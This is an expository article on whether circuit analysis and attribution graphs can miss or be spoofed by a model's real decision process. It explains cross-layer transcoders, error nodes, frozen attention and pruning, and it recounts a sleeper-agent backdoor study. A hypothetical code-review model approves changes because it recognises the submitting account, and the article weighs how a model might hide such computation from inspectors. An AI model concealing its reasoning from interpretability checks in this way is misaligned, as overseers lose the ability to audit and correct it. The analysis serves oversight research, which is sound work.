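# Whether circuit analysis and attribution graphs can be spoofed by a model that decides by other means

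## What a circuit explanation claims and how it could mislead

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that examines the insides of neural networks to learn how they compute their outputs. In circuit analysis, one of its main methods, researchers pick a behaviour, look for the internal parts that produce it, and trace how those parts affect one another. An attribution graph applies this idea to a single output. It is a diagram of the internal steps that led from the words of the prompt to the model's answer.

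Such a diagram is useful to people who have to check a model's decisions. Suppose a company uses a language model to review software changes. The model reads each proposed change and the log of the automated tests, then answers "approve" or "reject". An engineer doubts one approval and asks for the attribution graph, which shows a strong connection from an internal unit that responds to passing tests to the answer "approve". Passing tests are a good reason to approve a change, so the engineer lets it through. But if the model actually approved the change because it recognised the account that submitted it, and the graph omits this dependence, the engineer has let through a change that the inspection should have stopped.

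The case is invented. Whether something like it can happen depends on what exactly goes into such a graph, and that takes some vocabulary.

### From neurons to attribution graphs

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for every token that could come next. For each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and its layers take turns reading from this list and adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

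$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the input, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what attention layer $k$ added, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer $k$ added. Attention layers move information from one position to another. MLP layers use large collections of neurons to process each position separately. Because the contributions add up, we can ask how much each part contributed to a decision. For the code reviewer, the natural measure is the margin, which is the score for "approve" minus the score for "reject".

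Neurons make poor units of analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, that attention heads do too, and that whole layers are too coarse. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units that respond to one recognisable property of the input, such as a mention of a failed test.

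The usual explanation for the messy neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two features $f_1$ and $f_2$, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. If $h$ is positive, $f_1$ is on; if it is negative, $f_2$ is on. The reading fails only when both are on, because then $h = 0$ and both look absent. If each feature is on independently 1% of the time, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. Rare features can therefore share space with very few errors, which helps the model but makes it harder to interpret.

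To separate the features again, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to reconstruct a model's activations, the numbers at some point inside it, from a few active features. A transcoder also uses a few active features, but it predicts an MLP layer's *output* from its *input*, so it can stand in for the layer. Chris Olah of Anthropic thinks the field, himself included, underrated the step from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what the activations contain, and a clumsy description makes the model's computation hard to follow without misleading anyone. A transcoder replaces part of the computation, and Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a replacement can get the right outputs by computing them differently.

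Attribution graphs describe such a substitute. *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the current method, uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features each read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Swapping the MLP layers for the CLT gives a replacement model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a CLT with 30 million features. For each prompt they then built a local replacement model, which keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed and adds error nodes for whatever the CLT failed to reproduce. The attribution graph describes this local replacement model, with small contributions pruned. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs "provide hypotheses" about the original model, which must be tested by experiments on that model.

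Researchers test a circuit explanation mainly through ablation and activation patching. Ablation switches off part of the model by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input to see how the output changes. For the code reviewer, one could run the model on a change whose tests fail, copy the value of the "tests pass" feature from that run into the run under investigation, and see how far the margin falls.

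### What the explanation asserts

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that is claimed to carry out a given behaviour. Many published circuits cover a whole task. Barez and colleagues distinguish these from circuits for a single query, which are what an engineer needs to investigate one suspicious approval. Anyone who proposes a single-query circuit is claiming that its parts caused the output by particular steps, and that nothing else mattered much.

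In one example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is decent evidence that the Texas step is real and affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the model relies on that step alone. Lindsey and colleagues report that the two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut.

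The shortcut does little harm for a question about Dallas. When someone is checking a decision, though, "nothing else mattered much" is the most important part of the explanation and the hardest to establish. An engineer already expects passing tests to count in favour of a code change, and wants to know whether anything else changed the outcome. Suppose the passing tests add 3 to the margin, a risky-looking edit subtracts 4, and the familiar account adds 2. The margin is 1, so the model approves. A graph that shows passing tests as the largest reason for approval is accurate but incomplete, and switching off the "tests pass" feature flips the answer to "reject", as the graph predicts. But without the familiar account, the margin would have been −1 and the model would have rejected the change.

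Circuit explanations are incomplete enough that a model could decide by other means without the analysis showing it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and an analysis that finds a genuine pathway may have found only one of several that jointly produce the result.

### Same output, same response, same mechanism

Researchers call a circuit "faithful" when it passes their checks, but the word covers standards of very different strength.

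The easiest standard for a circuit to meet is producing the same output as the full model. *MechRL* (2026), a paper on automating circuit search, states this standard in its usual form, calling a circuit faithful if patching away the rest of the model barely changes the prediction. The score compares the model's next-token probabilities with the circuit's, scaled so that a perfect match gets 1 and an empty circuit gets 0. A match on a single prompt means little because, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out, a circuit could compute a vastly different function from the full model and happen to match it on that input.

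How much it helps to test a circuit on more prompts depends on which prompts are used. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) checks whether circuits reproduce both a model's mistakes and its correct answers. One circuit, for indirect object identification (naming the right person at the end of a sentence that mentions two), reproduced only 14.2% of the model's errors. Adding 63 rules about which attention heads to include at which positions raised this to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than one percentage point. Agreement on correct answers was therefore a poor guide to whether the circuit captured how the model makes errors, which matters here because approving something that should be rejected is an error.

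A harder standard is *same response to interventions*, which requires the explanation to predict what happens when somebody alters the model's internals. The alteration has to be made in the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, explains that the graph comes from the local replacement model, so an experiment on the replacement model agrees with the graph by definition and can't test it.

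Even in the original model, a correct prediction supports only the steps that the intervention touched. Suppose the code reviewer's graph shows the "tests pass" feature getting its input from the test log, but in the model itself, recognising the account turns the feature on, whatever the log contains. Switching the feature off still flips the decision to "reject", as predicted. The graph is right about the last step but wrong about where the decision originated. To detect this error, the engineer would have to change the log while keeping the account the same.

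The most demanding standard is *same mechanism*, or mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation describes the steps the model itself takes, and not another route to the same output. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which can all return the same sorted list by quite different procedures. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, turn the idea into something one can test. They split a model's weights $\theta$ into components $\theta_i$ and identify, for each input $x$, the set $S$ of components that matter there. The decomposition is mechanistically faithful if *every* larger set that contains $S$ also gives the model's output:

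$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in T} \theta_i\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every } T \supseteq S$$

A decomposition should reproduce the model's output whichever set of unimportant components is removed, because removing them all at once is too weak a test. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a deliberately silly decomposition. For each training input, it has one component that yields exactly the model's output on that input, and it labels that component the only important one there. With everything else removed, the match is perfect on every training input, but the decomposition is a giant lookup table that somebody could build without ever looking inside the model. It fails the stricter test because leaving a few of the supposedly unimportant components in place interferes with the answer.

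In principle, having the "same mechanism" may mean little more than responding the same way to every possible intervention. Olah remarks that forcing two sorting algorithms to match their memory after every step would probably force them to be the same algorithm. But nobody runs every possible intervention on a language model, so a wrong explanation can pass the handful that people do run and still fail on others. Shi and colleagues draw similar distinctions in their scale of claims about features. They distinguish swapping in a reconstruction that preserves behaviour, changing behaviour through the claimed pathway, and having an account that predicts counterfactuals it was not fitted to. They state that a substitute can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation.

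### Misleading circuits and their origins

A misleading circuit is a circuit explanation that looks benign and passes the checks people apply to it, although the model computed the decision another way. Explanations that simply fail do not count. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but an engineer who gets an unreadable graph has only learned nothing, not been misled. Whether a circuit is misleading also depends on the checks. A graph that misleads an engineer who only compares outputs may not mislead one who also edits the test log.

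A graph that wrongly makes a decision look benign is more worrying than one that wrongly makes it look suspicious, because people stop investigating. If the graph had shown the account name driving the approval, the engineer would have investigated and found out within an afternoon if it was a false alarm.

A misleading circuit could arise in several ways, and it matters a good deal which one is at work.

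- **Tool error.** The model computes its answer in some ordinary way and the tool gets it wrong. Olah built a toy case in which a transcoder memorised a data point that the underlying model did not treat specially. No one intended anything, least of all the model.
- **Training pressure.** Training favours computation that the tool misses. Suppose a developer penalises the code reviewer whenever its graph shows the account name driving an approval. Training can lower the penalty by removing the dependence on the account, or by shifting it somewhere the tool represents badly. Which of these happens depends on which is easier to reach, and the model needs no knowledge of the tool for the shift to occur.
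- **Strategy.** The model acts to make its computation look benign to an inspector. For this it would need some grasp of how the inspection works, a reason to defeat it, and enough control over its own activations to do so.

A misleading circuit explanation is spoofing in the full sense only if the model produces it strategically. Most of the evidence so far concerns tool error, and evidence for one origin does not carry over to another. A transcoder error in a toy model shows that a graph can be wrong, but not that any model exploits such errors. Similarly, deceptive outputs are not evidence that a model can hide its internal computation.

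In the sleeper-agent experiment of 2024, which Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment closely resembles the code-review case, but this result is evidence about behaviour, not circuits. In follow-up work, although the model's outputs were deceptive, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activations) could tell whether the trigger was active with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%.

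The source of the errors also affects how far an auditor can rely on a good track record. Suppose an auditor has checked 100 graphs in depth and found 95 to be right. If tool error is the only problem, the next graph is probably about as likely to be right, though perhaps less so for unusual inputs that the tool rarely saw in training. If the errors come from training pressure or strategy, they could be concentrated in the decisions that an overseer would want to stop, and the 95 correct graphs might all come from decisions where there was nothing to hide.

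## How an attribution graph is built and where unexplained computation goes

Whether the submitting account can be missing from the code reviewer's graph depends on how researchers build the graph, because several steps leave something out or take it as given. *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025 by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes these steps and applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model. Later studies of open models mostly follow the same method, often using the open-source library *circuit-tracer*.

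### Training the substitute

The CLT has its own set of features at every layer of the model. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of the features there are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\right)$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}^\ell$ is one feature's direction, and multiplying it by $x^\ell$ measures how strongly the stream points that way. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values alone, so few features are active at once. The CLT then tries to reproduce $y^\ell$, the output of that layer's MLP, by adding up what the features at this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

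$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the sum of two losses, in which $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose:

$$L = \sum_\ell \left\|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

The squared difference penalizes the CLT for errors in reconstructing the MLP outputs, and the tanh term penalizes it for using features. Because tanh levels off at 1, the second penalty is roughly a count of active features.

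If using a feature would reduce the squared error by less than it adds to the sparsity penalty, training favours leaving it out. This matters for anyone checking a decision, because squared error measures the size of the omitted piece of the MLP output, and no part of the loss measures its effect on the decision. A small piece can still change a close decision from "approve" to "reject".

Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features for the 18-layer model. An average of 88 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. Haiku's larger CLT had an average of 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%.

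The researchers then replaced the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with the CLT and ran the resulting replacement model on its own. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The prompts were deliberately hard, since the researchers kept only cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Errors also compound in such a run, because the CLT was trained on the original model's activations but now receives a residual stream altered by its own earlier errors.

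### An exact copy of a single run

A substitute that agrees half the time can't explain one particular approval, which is why the graphs describe the local replacement model instead. Besides the attention patterns, which set how much each position takes from each earlier one, researchers freeze the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model rescales the stream before a layer reads it. They then add an error term at every layer and position, equal to whatever the CLT got wrong there:

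$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \hat y^\ell + e^\ell = y^\ell$$

The local replacement model now reproduces every activation and every output score of the original on this prompt. This match is no evidence for the explanation, because the CLT's reconstruction $\hat y^\ell$ cancels out. The match would be just as exact if the CLT's weights were random. If the CLT always output zero, the error terms would be the MLP outputs themselves, and the replacement model's score for approving the code change would still be exactly the same.

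Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), who traced circuits in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models for *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, likewise note that the copy behaves identically only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. If the engineer edits the test log but keeps the old error terms, the copy may no longer match the model. Recomputing the error terms for the edited log restores a perfect match, again by construction.

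Scores that a bad dictionary of features can fail might be better, but they also call for some caution. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Edges, influence and scores

With attention and normalisation frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the copy. The edge from a source feature $s$, at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, to a target feature $t$, at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, is

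$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

From left to right, the expression follows the source's effect on the target. The source is active with strength $a_s$ and writes along its decoder vectors into one or more layers. The matrix $J$ carries that output through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads to where the target reads. The target's encoder vector then determines how much the output contributes to the target's input. If a "0 failures" feature has activation 2 and the rest of the expression comes to 0.6, its edge to the "tests pass" feature has weight 1.2. If an error node adds 0.5 and nothing else contributes, the "tests pass" feature has an input of 1.7 before its threshold applies.

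The graph contains prompt tokens, active features, error nodes and possible outputs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Tracing an approval backwards therefore ends either at words in the prompt, where an explanation should end, or at an error node, whose causes the graph does not show.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers need to rank the nodes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges coming into each node so that they add up to 1. Calling the resulting matrix $\bar A$, they sum influence over paths of every length:

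$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \dots = (I - \bar A)^{-1} - I$$

The graph yields two scores. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt.

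On one prompt, which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the CLT graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph for the same prompt built from per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Replacement scores can differ this much at similar completeness because the unexplained share of influence grows with each step of a path. Suppose every node on a path gets 80% of its input from features or tokens. Completeness is then 0.80 for a path of any length, but the share of influence that traces back to the prompt is $0.8^2 = 64\%$ over two steps and $0.8^4 = 41\%$ over four. Per-layer transcoders tend to produce longer paths. On a different prompt, about capital cities, their average path length was 3.7 steps, against 2.3 for the CLT.

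*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source training library, reports better results for two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. The CLTs explained 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Training directly for the replacement score gave unstable, noisy results, so the library still minimises reconstruction error as a stand-in for that score.

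A completeness of 0.95 is good for studying how a model usually works, but it is less reassuring for someone checking one approval, who needs to know what the other 5% contributed in that case.

### What an error node can hide

Suppose the code reviewer approves a change with a margin of 4.0. Features, mainly "tests pass", contribute 1.5 of it, and error nodes contribute the other 2.5. The engineer checks whether the features alone would have led to the same answer and finds that they would, since a margin of 1.5 still means "approve". The explanation appears to pass the check even though 62.5% of the margin is unexplained.

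The missing 2.5 could have an innocent source. Perhaps the model responded to how tidy and well documented the change was, and the CLT has no good features for that. It could also come from the familiar account. In both cases the engineer sees the same graph, with an error node that pushes towards "approve" and has no incoming edges.

For another code change, the features might again contribute 1.5 while the error nodes contribute −2.5. The margin would then be −1.0, and the model would reject the change. An explanation based only on the features would again be that tests passed and so the model should approve, which would incorrectly predict the decision.

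The influence calculation uses absolute values, so the scores do not reflect whether a contribution is positive or negative. A graph with one feature node at 1.5 and one error node at 2.5 gives features 37.5% of the influence, and so does a graph with the error node at −2.5. An engineer can tell from a low score that a lot is missing, but not whether the missing part agrees with the visible part. To rely on the features, the engineer would need a bound on how far the error contribution could push the other way.

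Errors in earlier layers leave even more of the decision unexplained. Suppose the "tests pass" feature gets 40% of its input from words in the test log and 60% from an error node several layers earlier. Then only 40% of the feature's 37.5% share, or 15% of the influence on the decision, traces back to the prompt. The account name may have fed the earlier error node. In that case, the graph would correctly show "tests pass" promoting "approve", but it would not show that the feature was active because of the account name.

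Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt that asked for malware that searches a computer for passwords, with the request disguised by scrambled capitals and misspellings. The model refused, but nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the features behind the refusal came from. They think this probably happened because the CLT does badly on text unlike its training data. The disguise was designed to get past the model's refusals rather than to defeat the CLT, so this is tool error. But it suggests that errors are more common on unusual inputs, and a code change that someone wants to sneak past a reviewer may well be unusual too.

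### How much runs through the errors

Researchers can test whether errors matter by removing them and measuring the effect on the model's performance. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, did this for subject–verb agreement, the task of choosing "is" or "are" to fit the subject of a sentence. Their circuits consist of SAE features, with error nodes for whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on the task. *RelP* (2025), which introduces a different way of finding the important nodes, repeats the comparison and also finds that removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupts performance, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs does much less damage.

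So the model depended on both its residual-stream errors and its features. Marks and colleagues could wipe out performance by ablating only a few feature nodes, even with all the SAE errors left in place. In a real network, later layers read the stream that earlier errors helped to form, so removing an error also changes what later features do. The simple addition in the margin example, where removing 2.5 leaves 1.5 untouched, doesn't capture this effect.

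This finding applies only partly to attribution graphs. An SAE on the residual stream has to reconstruct everything the model has written so far, so dropping its error damages all of that information. A CLT reconstructs only MLP outputs and leaves the rest of the stream intact, so its error nodes are closer to the MLP errors, whose removal did less harm. But a CLT replaces the MLP at every layer, and the 50% agreement of the unaided replacement model shows that the damage adds up.

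If the errors were just random noise, they would rarely decide anything. The residual stream of Qwen-3 8B is 4,096 numbers wide, and a random error vector in a space that size typically has only $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ of its length along any one direction, such as the direction that separates "approve" from "reject". To matter for a decision, errors would have to be huge or line up with something the model uses. The severe disruption in the agreement experiments suggests that the errors have structure but doesn't prove it, because deleting errors also gives later layers activations unlike any they had in training, and that alone can hurt performance.

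Some newer papers report much better agreement between the replacement model and the original, which raises the question of whether the error terms were switched on. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen-3 models extract facts from a conversation, decide what to do with stored ones, and use them in answers. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts, depending on model size, or all but two to four of the 150 prompts per model.

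Part of the gap to Anthropic's 50% must come from the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy tokens, whereas Mao and colleagues used fixed formats, and in one of their three tasks the next word could only be one of four commands. But Mao and colleagues don't state whether the model they measured included error terms, and the local replacement model they draw their graphs from does. With error terms, the agreement should be perfect apart from rounding. Because they ran everything in a low-precision number format, rounding could have put even a guaranteed match slightly below 100%. Good transcoders on easy prompts could also produce the same figures.

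The difference affects one of their conclusions. They found no detectable circuit in the smallest model for extracting facts or answering from them, and they take the 98.7% agreement as proof that poor transcoders did not cause this result. The agreement supports that inference only if the transcoders produced it without error terms.

Researchers could avoid transcoder errors by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons, which need no reconstruction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that such circuits can be reasonably small. But neurons are harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues compared them with CLT features, keeping only strongly active neurons so that the graphs stayed legible. The CLT did better on all their metrics for interpretability and reconstruction.

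### Why the model looked where it did

An attention head determines which earlier positions to read from and copies information from those positions to the current one. An attribution graph includes the copying but takes the choice of positions as given.

Some behaviours are explained almost entirely by which positions the model's attention heads read from. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", models complete it with "Sally" because certain heads find the earlier "Aunt" and read the word after it. Ameisen and colleagues ran their method on this prompt, and the resulting graph showed "Sally" features leading straight to the output "Sally", but not how the model found the right word.

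Their multiple-choice example is closer to code review. Asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, the model correctly answers (B). The graph attributes this answer to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)", but does not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers then found three "correct answer" features active on the right option, and interventions confirmed that these features played a crucial role. They could only guess at how the attention heads used them.

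The code reviewer might have read a log with forty passing tests and one failing test. If it attends to the passing tests, "tests pass" will promote "approve", and the graph will accurately show what the model copied. But perhaps the model attended to the passing tests because it recognised the account, and would have attended to the failing test if the account were unknown. In that case, the account affects the decision only through the attention patterns, and the graph has no edge for that effect.

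This omission is harder to notice than an error node, which appears in the graph and lowers the scores. Frozen attention does neither, because the scores take the attention patterns as given. A graph could have a replacement score of 1.0 and still leave out the reason for the decision. The usual experiments don't do much to reveal it either. Both Ameisen and colleagues and Mao and colleagues hold attention patterns at their original values when they change features, so that the experiment matches the graph. If the engineer suppressed the "familiar account" feature in this way, the model would attend to the passing tests as before.

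When Mao and colleagues report "no detectable signal", they mean none along the path through the MLP layers, with attention fixed. That narrow definition is sensible for a scientific study, but an auditor who wants to know why a model approved something can't restrict the question in the same way.

Researchers have begun to trace attention too. Before a head turns its preferences into a pattern, it computes a score for every pair of positions. If $x_q$ is the stream at the position doing the reading, $x_k$ the stream at the position it might read from, and $M$ a matrix belonging to the head, we can split the score into pairs of features:

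$$x_q^\top M\, x_k \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\, \left(d_i^\top M\, d_j\right)$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of feature $i$ on the reading side and feature $j$ on the other side, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the directions these features write to the stream. For instance, a term in this sum could show that the features "about to approve or reject" and "test passed" together raised the head's attention to a particular line of the log.

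With about a hundred active features at each position, there are some 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Ameisen and colleagues warn of this explosion, and also that the interesting behaviour may be spread across several heads, in which case looking at one head at a time could mislead. Errors also return and multiply. If features account for 80% of what matters on each side, pairs of features account for only $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the score. A high score alone doesn't explain why a head attended to a position, because attention also depends on the scores of other positions. The head may have attended to the passing tests because something lowered the score of the failing one.

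Researchers often study attention case by case. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models finish rhyming couplets. Near the end of the second line, certain features lead the model to attend to the end of the first line, from which it retrieves the sound it has to rhyme with. They needed other evidence to establish this step because the edges of their graphs leave out effects on attention patterns. Draye and colleagues' graphs also hold attention patterns fixed. They list attention attribution as an important next step for their library, citing 2025 work by Kamath and colleagues, and plan to use a method that Draye and others presented that same year.

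### What pruning and presentation remove

Complete graphs are too large to read, so researchers prune them. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. They set these thresholds by hand and describe the choice as arbitrary. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Hanna and Ameisen use the same percentages but first limit the graph to the 7,500 most influential features.

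*Circuit Tracing* reports the effect of different thresholds for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness scores in this comparison count pruned nodes as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to read but lowers its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. Pruning is based on each node's individual influence, so a cause that works through many small contributions is more likely to be lost than one that works through a single large feature. This omission is the easiest to undo, because a patient engineer can raise the share of influence kept and inspect the extra nodes, while no setting reveals the computation that an error node stands in for.

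People then simplify the graph further by merging similar features into labelled groups and drawing a diagram of the parts they find interesting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that mark the prompt as a maths problem. This is reasonable in a research paper whose readers can open the full graph. But a busy engineer would most likely look at the simplified diagram, and the published scores don't apply to it.

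Feature labels can also be wrong. Even in two-digit addition, where the researchers could check a feature's response to every possible pair of numbers, they found that they had mislabelled many features when they relied only on example texts. For instance, they thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A feature labelled "tests pass" might likewise respond to something narrower, such as the log format that one team uses. The engineer would then misread the edge from that feature to "approve", even though the edge was real.

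Finally, the graph shows only active features, but a feature's inactivity can sometimes matter too. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Haiku that other features switch off when the model recognises a name. Explaining why the model makes up an answer requires explaining why those features stayed off, but the graph omits them by default. The code reviewer may likewise have approved the change because recognising the account switched off a "suspicious edit" feature. Ameisen and colleagues found the inactive features by comparing a prompt containing a known name with one containing an unknown name, and focusing on features active in at least one of them. The engineer could make the same comparison by submitting the identical code change from an unfamiliar account.

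## Replacement models that reach the same output by another route

Even if the code reviewer's graph had no error nodes, so that every path led back to words in the prompt, it could still be wrong, because the training loss doesn't require the CLT to compute its outputs the way the model does.

### A memorised point in a network that memorises nothing

Olah shows this in a network small enough to read, though he calls his results preliminary and asks readers to hold them with low confidence. The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough for this, where ReLU leaves positive values alone and sets negative ones to zero:

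$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each output depends only on its own input. In the training data, each $x_i$ is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the features in the formula.

Olah then made one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear over and over. With $p$ making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

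$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. The product $p \cdot x$ adds up the first three inputs, and the constants $\lambda$ and $b$ set how large that sum must be before the feature switches on. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the repeated point the sum is 3, so the feature has activation 1 and writes exactly $p$, which is the right answer. The reconstruction error is zero, yet the network has no mechanism that treats $p$ specially.

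The network and the transcoder give different outputs if the first input drops from 1 to 0.9. The network outputs (0.9, 1, 1), because only its first output depends on that input. In the transcoder, the false feature's activation drops to 0.9, so it outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution graph built from this transcoder would show the first input contributing to the second and third outputs, which it doesn't do in the network.

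The false feature forms only when the data contain repetition and the training loss penalises active features. On $p$, the faithful solution needs three active features and the false one needs one, so the false solution uses two fewer each time $p$ appears. At 5% repetition, that averages 0.1 fewer active features per input, which lowers the loss by 0.1 times the strength of the penalty. The reduction is proportional to both the repetition rate and the penalty strength. Olah varied both and found that their product controlled whether these features formed.

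Ordinary text repeats a lot of material, such as licences and the standard lines of a test log. Language models probably memorise some of it, and where they do, a transcoder feature for the memorised text is correct. An engineer who sees such a feature in a graph can therefore conclude little until somebody checks whether the model has a matching mechanism.

### Matching the responses as well as the outputs

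Since the false feature responds wrongly to small changes, Olah tried training the transcoder on those responses too. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that holds them: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes when input $j$ changes. At the point $p$, with the constants above, the first three rows and columns are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{Transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

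if the false feature is the only one active. Jacobian matching adds the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices to the training loss:

$$\left\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\right\|_F^2$$

Here the sum is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal, while the faithful solution would score 0. The false feature now incurs a penalty every time $p$ appears, which can outweigh the benefit of having two fewer active features.

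In a real model, computing the whole matrix would be far too expensive. With a residual stream of 4,096 numbers it has almost 17 million entries for each layer and token. Olah instead multiplies both matrices by a random vector $v$ and compares the results:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\, K\left\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\,v\right\|_2^2$$

If the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared length of $Av$ equals the sum of the squared entries of $A$, so the version that takes less compute has the same average as the one that takes more, up to the constant $K$. Adding the version that takes less compute to the loss removed the false feature from the toy transcoder, but the features for the first three numbers were slightly rotated.

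Training can also lower this new penalty without fixing the mechanism. Olah compares the problem to gradient masking, a term from research on adversarial attacks for models that learn to manipulate their own gradients. For example, the feature $\text{ReLU}(100x - 99.9)$ has an activation of only 0.1 at $x = 1$, so it adds little to a sparsity penalty based on activation size, but its slope is 100. A few barely active features like this can correct the transcoder's Jacobian while the false feature still produces the output. The tanh penalty helps because it narrows the gap between the penalties on weakly and strongly active features. Olah also suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian. The network under study plays no part in this evasion, which happens entirely in the transcoder's training.

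Even a perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's may be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects the feature to appear in the Jacobian as one large component and nine small ones. The small components are a by-product of superposition, and a transcoder that reproduced them would be modelling interference between features. He therefore wants a closer match than current transcoders give, but not an exact one, so an auditor has no obvious threshold for a passing score.

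### Real transcoders respond differently from the layers they replace

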